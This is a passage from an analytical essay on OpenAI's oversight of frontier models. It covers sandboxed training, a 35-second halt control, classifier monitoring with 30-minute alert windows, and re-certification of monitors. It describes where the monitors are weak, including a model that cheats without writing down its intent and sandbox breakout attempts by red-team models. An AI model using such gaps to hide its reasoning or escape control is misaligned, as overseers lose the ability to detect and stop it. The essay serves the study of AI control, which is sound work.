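The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models. Older processes put more emphasis on the use of finished models. The systemic risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

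OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During research, when there is less evidence that the model behaves well, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI states that these requirements slow its releases.

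This is a form of re-certification, since each version needs new evidence before it can advance, but the evidence comes from tests and expert judgement. Little of that evidence carries over to the next version, because a sandbox that contained the last model may not contain a more capable one, even if the sandbox is unchanged. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out.

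### Whether supervision copes better

Runtime assurance needs a checkable boundary and a safe fallback, and a training run plausibly has both. The boundary is the edge of the sandbox, and the fallback is to stop the run, which delays research but puts nobody in danger. According to IT之家, OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project does not have to build its own.

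It is difficult to decide when to stop. OpenAI's monitoring, as Help Net Security describes it, works more slowly than a Simplex decision module. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could do a lot in an hour, and no fallback can recall data that has already been sent outside the company's systems.

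The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. As with other runtime assurance, releasing new versions more often hardly increases this overhead.

However, unlike a Simplex proof, much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on how the supervised system reaches its decisions. OpenAI notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. A new version that reasons differently could weaken the supervision, so the supervision needs re-certification too. For this reason, the company measures, during training and again before deployment, how well monitors can detect bad behaviour.

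Outside a sandbox, the boundary and the fallback are both harder to identify. A program can check whether an agent is about to contact a forbidden address, but not whether its report to the user is honest. Stopping the agent may also cause harm, for example if it has moved only half of a company's records to a new system. Supervision works better than proof when change is rapid, but mainly where engineers can describe the danger in terms of permissions, addresses or physical limits.

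If neither proofs nor monitors can keep up, developers can slow the models' improvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Pachocki has proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Mint reports that these limits could be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect.
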